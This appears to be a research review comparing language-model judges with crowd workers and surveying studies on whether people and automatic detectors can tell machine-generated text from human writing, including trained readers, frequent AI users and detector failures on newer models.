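Many researchers now have a language model do the rating. In some tasks, crowd workers have set a low standard for it to beat. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood asked 124 Prolific workers to mark errors in short hotel summaries, with the hotel's description available for comparison. They ran three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks. One check was a summary that said a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed.

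These workers tended to mark too many errors. Experts at the travel company trivago examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description, they assumed the summary had invented it.

The researchers tried three models as judges, and two of them, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's o3-mini, passed the attention check. On the real summaries, however, o3-mini missed most of the errors that people reported, while GPT-4o marked far too many and often gave nonsensical reasons. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these faults may be out of date. A more lasting reason for caution is the finding that a judge can catch an obvious error and still be unreliable on subtle ones.

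*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a model judge with people on a more subjective task. It tests whether chat assistants support users' control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions or leaving major decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 scored the assistants' answers, and 468 Prolific workers scored 900 of them, with about five people per answer. Agreement (alpha) was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, and 0.320 between one person and the average of the others.

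It is tempting to conclude that o3 was a better judge than the typical worker, but it may only have been more consistent. A simple way to think about a person's rating is:

rating = true quality + shared bias + individual error

Averaging many people's scores cancels out some of their individual errors but not the bias they share. A single worker's score still contains all of that worker's individual error, so a model that scores consistently can match the average more closely than the worker does without being any better at recognizing quality. It may even do so because it has the same bias. If 70% of raters prefer a confident answer containing a factual error to a cautious, correct one, a judge that chooses the correct answer appears to be wrong because it disagrees with the majority.

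Sturgeon and colleagues did not assume the crowd workers were right. When the researchers looked at cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. This is some evidence in o3's favor, but the check was informal and the researchers had designed the benchmark themselves.

Even a crude measure can match human judgments fairly well. On another set of hotel summaries, Schmidtová and colleagues counted how many of each summary's words also appeared in the hotel's description. The result had a correlation of 0.63 with the human judgments of error, although a word count can easily miss the difference between "has a pool" and "has no pool".

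In machine translation, flawed human ratings gave the wrong answer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* describes how the field's annual competition relied for years on people's overall scores for each translation. As systems improved, these scores often placed human translations below machine ones. When experts marked individual errors instead, the human translations ranked higher. The automatic metrics also matched the experts' judgments better than they matched the overall scores, even though some of those metrics were trained on the overall scores, so judging the metrics by the old ratings had made them look worse than they were.

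Researchers can learn more about a judge, human or machine, by using errors they have planted or answers that experts have had time to check. Such checking is expensive. In one detailed procedure described in the same survey, evaluators needed 20 to 30 minutes to check the accuracy of a 300-word text, at a cost of about $30, but they found kinds of errors that automatic metrics had missed.

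## Can people recognise machine-generated text after all?

Clark and colleagues tested online workers who had little or no preparation and saw only about 100 words of each text. Other researchers have tried different readers, incentives and models, and people did far better in some of those studies.

### Preparation and incentives

Ippolito and colleagues tested whether people could recognise GPT-2 text. Readers saw 16 tokens (words or parts of words) and guessed whether a person or a machine had written them, then saw twice as much text and guessed again, and so on up to 192 tokens. MTurk workers were right only about half the time even on the full excerpts, although GPT-2 was weaker than GPT-3.

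The researchers then gave the task to university students, after working through ten examples with them as a group. The students were right 71.4% of the time on the full excerpts, and the best of them were right at least 85% of the time. Their lead over the crowd workers is much larger than the five points that three practice texts added in the 2021 study. But the training may explain only part of that lead, because the students also differed from the workers in other ways and may have taken more care.

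Ippolito and colleagues also trained software to classify the same kinds of text, and found that it notices different things than people do. When GPT-2 could pick only from the 40 most likely next words, the students' accuracy was 64% and the best classifier's was 88%. When GPT-2 could also pick less likely words, the figures were 77% and 81%. Unlikely words more often lead to contradictions and nonsense, which people notice. Avoiding them reduces these mistakes but makes the model use common words too often, which software can measure but readers rarely see. The temperature setting in the 2021 study also favored likely words, so it may have removed some mistakes that the evaluators would have caught.

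Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Real or Fake Text?*, studied a game that Clark and colleagues had listed as an alternative to standalone ratings. Each passage has ten sentences, and the first is always human-written. Players see the rest one at a time and try to stop at the first machine-written sentence. Most of the machine text came from the largest version of GPT-2. Players found the exact point 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Some players were much better than others.

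The players were students in two sections of a university AI course. One group earned the same extra credit regardless of score, and did not improve with practice. The other group received a detailed guide to spotting machine text and earned credit in proportion to their points. Their scores rose, with a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score. Either the guide or the incentive could explain the improvement. In an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, but keener students may be more likely both to read a guide and to score well.

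Players often missed even obvious changes. When the passage switched to an unrelated news article, they averaged 2.75 points out of 5, compared with 2.08 across all rounds. The 23.4% figure may therefore partly reflect haste or strict scoring.

Recipes were the easiest domain in the game, although they had been the hardest for people judging GPT-2 in the 2021 study. Dugan and colleagues think the list of ingredients helped, because players could check each step against it and notice, for example, added cream that wasn't on the list. The 2021 evaluators commented mostly on form, so they may have had similar clues and not used them.

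### Feedback without explanations

The Czech study by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), which also appeared as *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested the effect of feedback alone. Each participant read 17 pairs of texts of about 100 words and had to pick the human one in each pair. Both texts continued the same original, one written by its author and the other by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Participants who saw the right answer after every pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not.

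The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose about 5% from one pair to the next. Nobody told them what to look for, so they weren't just repeating the researchers' advice. In the 2021 study, participants may have been doing that when their comments changed after the Examples training.

Pairs are easier to judge than single texts because the reader can compare the two. Under standard signal detection theory, 65.1% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 0.55, or roughly 61% accuracy on single texts. That is still higher than the 55% achieved with the best training in the 2021 study, even though the texts came from a newer model. However, the language and the participants were also different.

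Without feedback, participants were least accurate at the highest confidence rating, where they were right less than half the time. They tended to assume that the more readable text was human, but they found GPT-4o's text more readable in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption, and participants who received it were usually right when they felt confident.

### People who write with AI

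Milička and colleagues found that people who often used AI were no better at the task than others. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found a large advantage for a narrower group, people who regularly use AI to write or edit text.

The researchers hired freelancers to read nonfiction articles from American publications, mixed with machine-written articles that had the same titles and subtitles. On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use AI for writing caught 56.7% of the GPT-4o articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. Their accuracy was about 52%, no better than people had done with GPT-3's news articles in OpenAI's own test. Five people who often used AI for writing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%, an accuracy of about 94%, without training or feedback. These five judged 300 articles in all,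 including some written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-Pro, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

Five people are a very small sample. One was the top scorer among the first five recruits, and the researchers then chose four more for their similar backgrounds, not their scores, so it is impressive that all four did well. But people who edit machine text for a living may also be unusually careful readers, and the study cannot separate that skill from familiarity with AI. The articles were also up to 1,000 words long, which gave readers far more text to judge than the 2021 excerpts did.

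Experience with one model also didn't always carry over to the next. One of the five experts caught 86.7% of the GPT-4o articles and all of Claude's, but only 16.7% of o1-Pro's, because this expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Attempts to disguise machine text fooled the same expert and several automatic detectors, but never a majority of the five.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. The non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine, whereas the experts knew the particular words that chat models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Each expert also had favorite clues. One noticed that GPT-4o and Claude kept naming people Emily or Sarah, and another checked whether quotations sounded natural. A majority vote worked well because the experts were mostly right and tended to make different mistakes.

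The two studies' findings about experience may be compatible. Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models for any purpose, and some of the non-experts in the other study also used them, though not for writing. People probably learn less about a chatbot's prose by asking it for a recipe than by correcting its drafts every day.

### Automatic detectors

Russell and colleagues ran several automatic detectors on the same articles. The table gives the percentage of machine articles caught, with the percentage of human articles wrongly flagged in brackets. Each cell covers 30 articles of each kind, so one article counts for 3.3 percentage points.

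| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
| Pangram (commercial) | 100 (0) | 100 (3.3) | 100 (0) |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (0) | 76.7 (0) |
| Binoculars (open source) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 73.3 (0) |
| RADAR (open source) | 66.7 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (3.3) |

Pangram was about as good as the experts together, while the weaker detectors had trouble with the newer model. By late 2026, general-purpose language models had caught up. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) took more than 36,000 documents from 24 collections and simply asked such models whether a person or an AI had written them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one as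 AI-written and Pangram none. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o had been only 55% accurate at identifying who wrote the prose.

One of the researchers works at Pangram, although the finding that general models match the company's product does little to promote it. In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts or on texts from three recent models. Software is also far cheaper than people. Five experts paid the freelancers' rate of $2 per article would cost $10,000 for a thousand articles, while Desai and colleagues paid about $27 to use OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a thousand documents.

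Detectors are less reliable when a model rewrites what a person has written. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. An earlier version of Pangram, 3.3.2, wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 original abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

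The researchers also trained their own detectors on each company's past models. These usually worked on the next model, but sometimes failed suddenly. One caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, after detectors of the same kind had caught more than 99% of the previous Meta model's. The biggest failures came when a new model's vocabulary had changed most. The expert who failed on o1-Pro had similarly learned clues that no longer applied.

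### Evidence that most people still can't tell

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people generally cannot reliably tell AI content from human content. Only two of the review's 24 estimates of accuracy on text were clearly above chance. In one of the reviewed studies, 60 trainee teachers judging school essays were 49.9% accurate, the same figure as in the 2021 study.

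The count of two makes people look worse than they were. Ramos calculated each confidence interval with the number of raters as the sample size, as though each person had made a single judgment. With *n* raters, an estimate then counts as above chance only if

accuracy > 50% + 98%/√*n*.

The threshold for counting as above chance is about 72% accuracy for 20 raters and an impossible 119% for two. In one of the studies, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Even if both had scored 100%, the interval would have started at 34%, so the result could not have counted as above chance.

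This caution is partly justified, because two people cannot represent everyone. But such a study leaves open whether people in general would do well or badly, and it doesn't show that they are guessing. Across the studies of application statements and academic writing, the average accuracy weighted by sample size was 58%, which is poor but better than chance. Many of the raters were surgeons, lecturers or other experts in the subject of the texts. The researchers had not usually chosen them for their experience with AI writing, so their results are compatible with those of the five frequent users.

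The two text estimates that passed the test were quite different. In one study, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a story 66% of the time. In the other, participants chatted with a partner and judged whether it was a person or an AI. They were right 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them that the partner might be an AI, and 52% if not. That study had only 21 participants, but it raises the possibility that people miss machine text they could recognize if they were looking for it. The 2021 evaluators had received such a warning, so the lack of one cannot explain their result.

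Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot tell machine-generated text from human writing. On a website called JudgeGPT, 1,054 people rated news texts on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and their ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly. But about 98% of the texts were machine-generated. If the 2,318 judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a fairly large difference.

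The published counts are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues state that every participant judged at least five texts, which would require more than 5,000 judgments. All six models were also old by 2026, and the newest was GPT-4o. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether people can recognize machine text, and it provides no evidence about the latest models.

### Was GPT-3 text unusually hard to spot?

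The original GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text. Chat models are base models with further training, such as RLHF, which seems to give them a distinctive style. Most of the experts' clues, such as favourite words, lists of three and uplifting conclusions, are features of that style. GPT-3 may have been especially hard to detect because it made fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-2 but did not yet write like a chat model.

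Some evidence from automatic detectors supports this. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their chat versions the same human-written openings to continue. They kept the lengths similar and filtered out broken text from the base models. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat versions' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. These figures don't directly measure what human readers can detect, and commercial detectors may do badly on base models partly because their makers concentrate on the chat models that people use.

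Studies of style give more mixed results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares models with human writing on several dimensions of style. Davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, did very well on one dimension where most other models failed. Yet *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that all 13 models it covers, including base models, departed from human style on at least 15 of 24 features. Readers may find these differences harder to notice in text from base models.

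None of the studies described here directly tested experienced readers on text from both kinds of model, at the same length and on the same subjects. We therefore can't infer from the frequent users' success with chat models how well they would have done with the GPT-3 texts of 2021.

### How later papers cite the study

Several papers from 2026 overstate the 2021 study's findings. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites it as evidence that people cannot reliably distinguish human from language-model output, without mentioning that the result concerned crowd workers and GPT-3. Loth and colleagues list it among experiments that "consistently" found people near chance, although the workers who judged GPT-2 text scored 57.9%.

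Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, reports the 55% correctly but introduces it with "Training does not close the gap". That is too strong, because the study tested only short training. Dibia does add that detection ability varies among readers, giving frequent AI users as an example.

In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues write that trained evaluators did only slightly better than chance, "particularly for shorter texts". Unlike Ippolito and colleagues, Clark and colleagues did not vary text length.

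*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), by contrast, correctly reports that only the training with examples produced a significant improvement. It also describes an experiment that uses the same approach on health advice.
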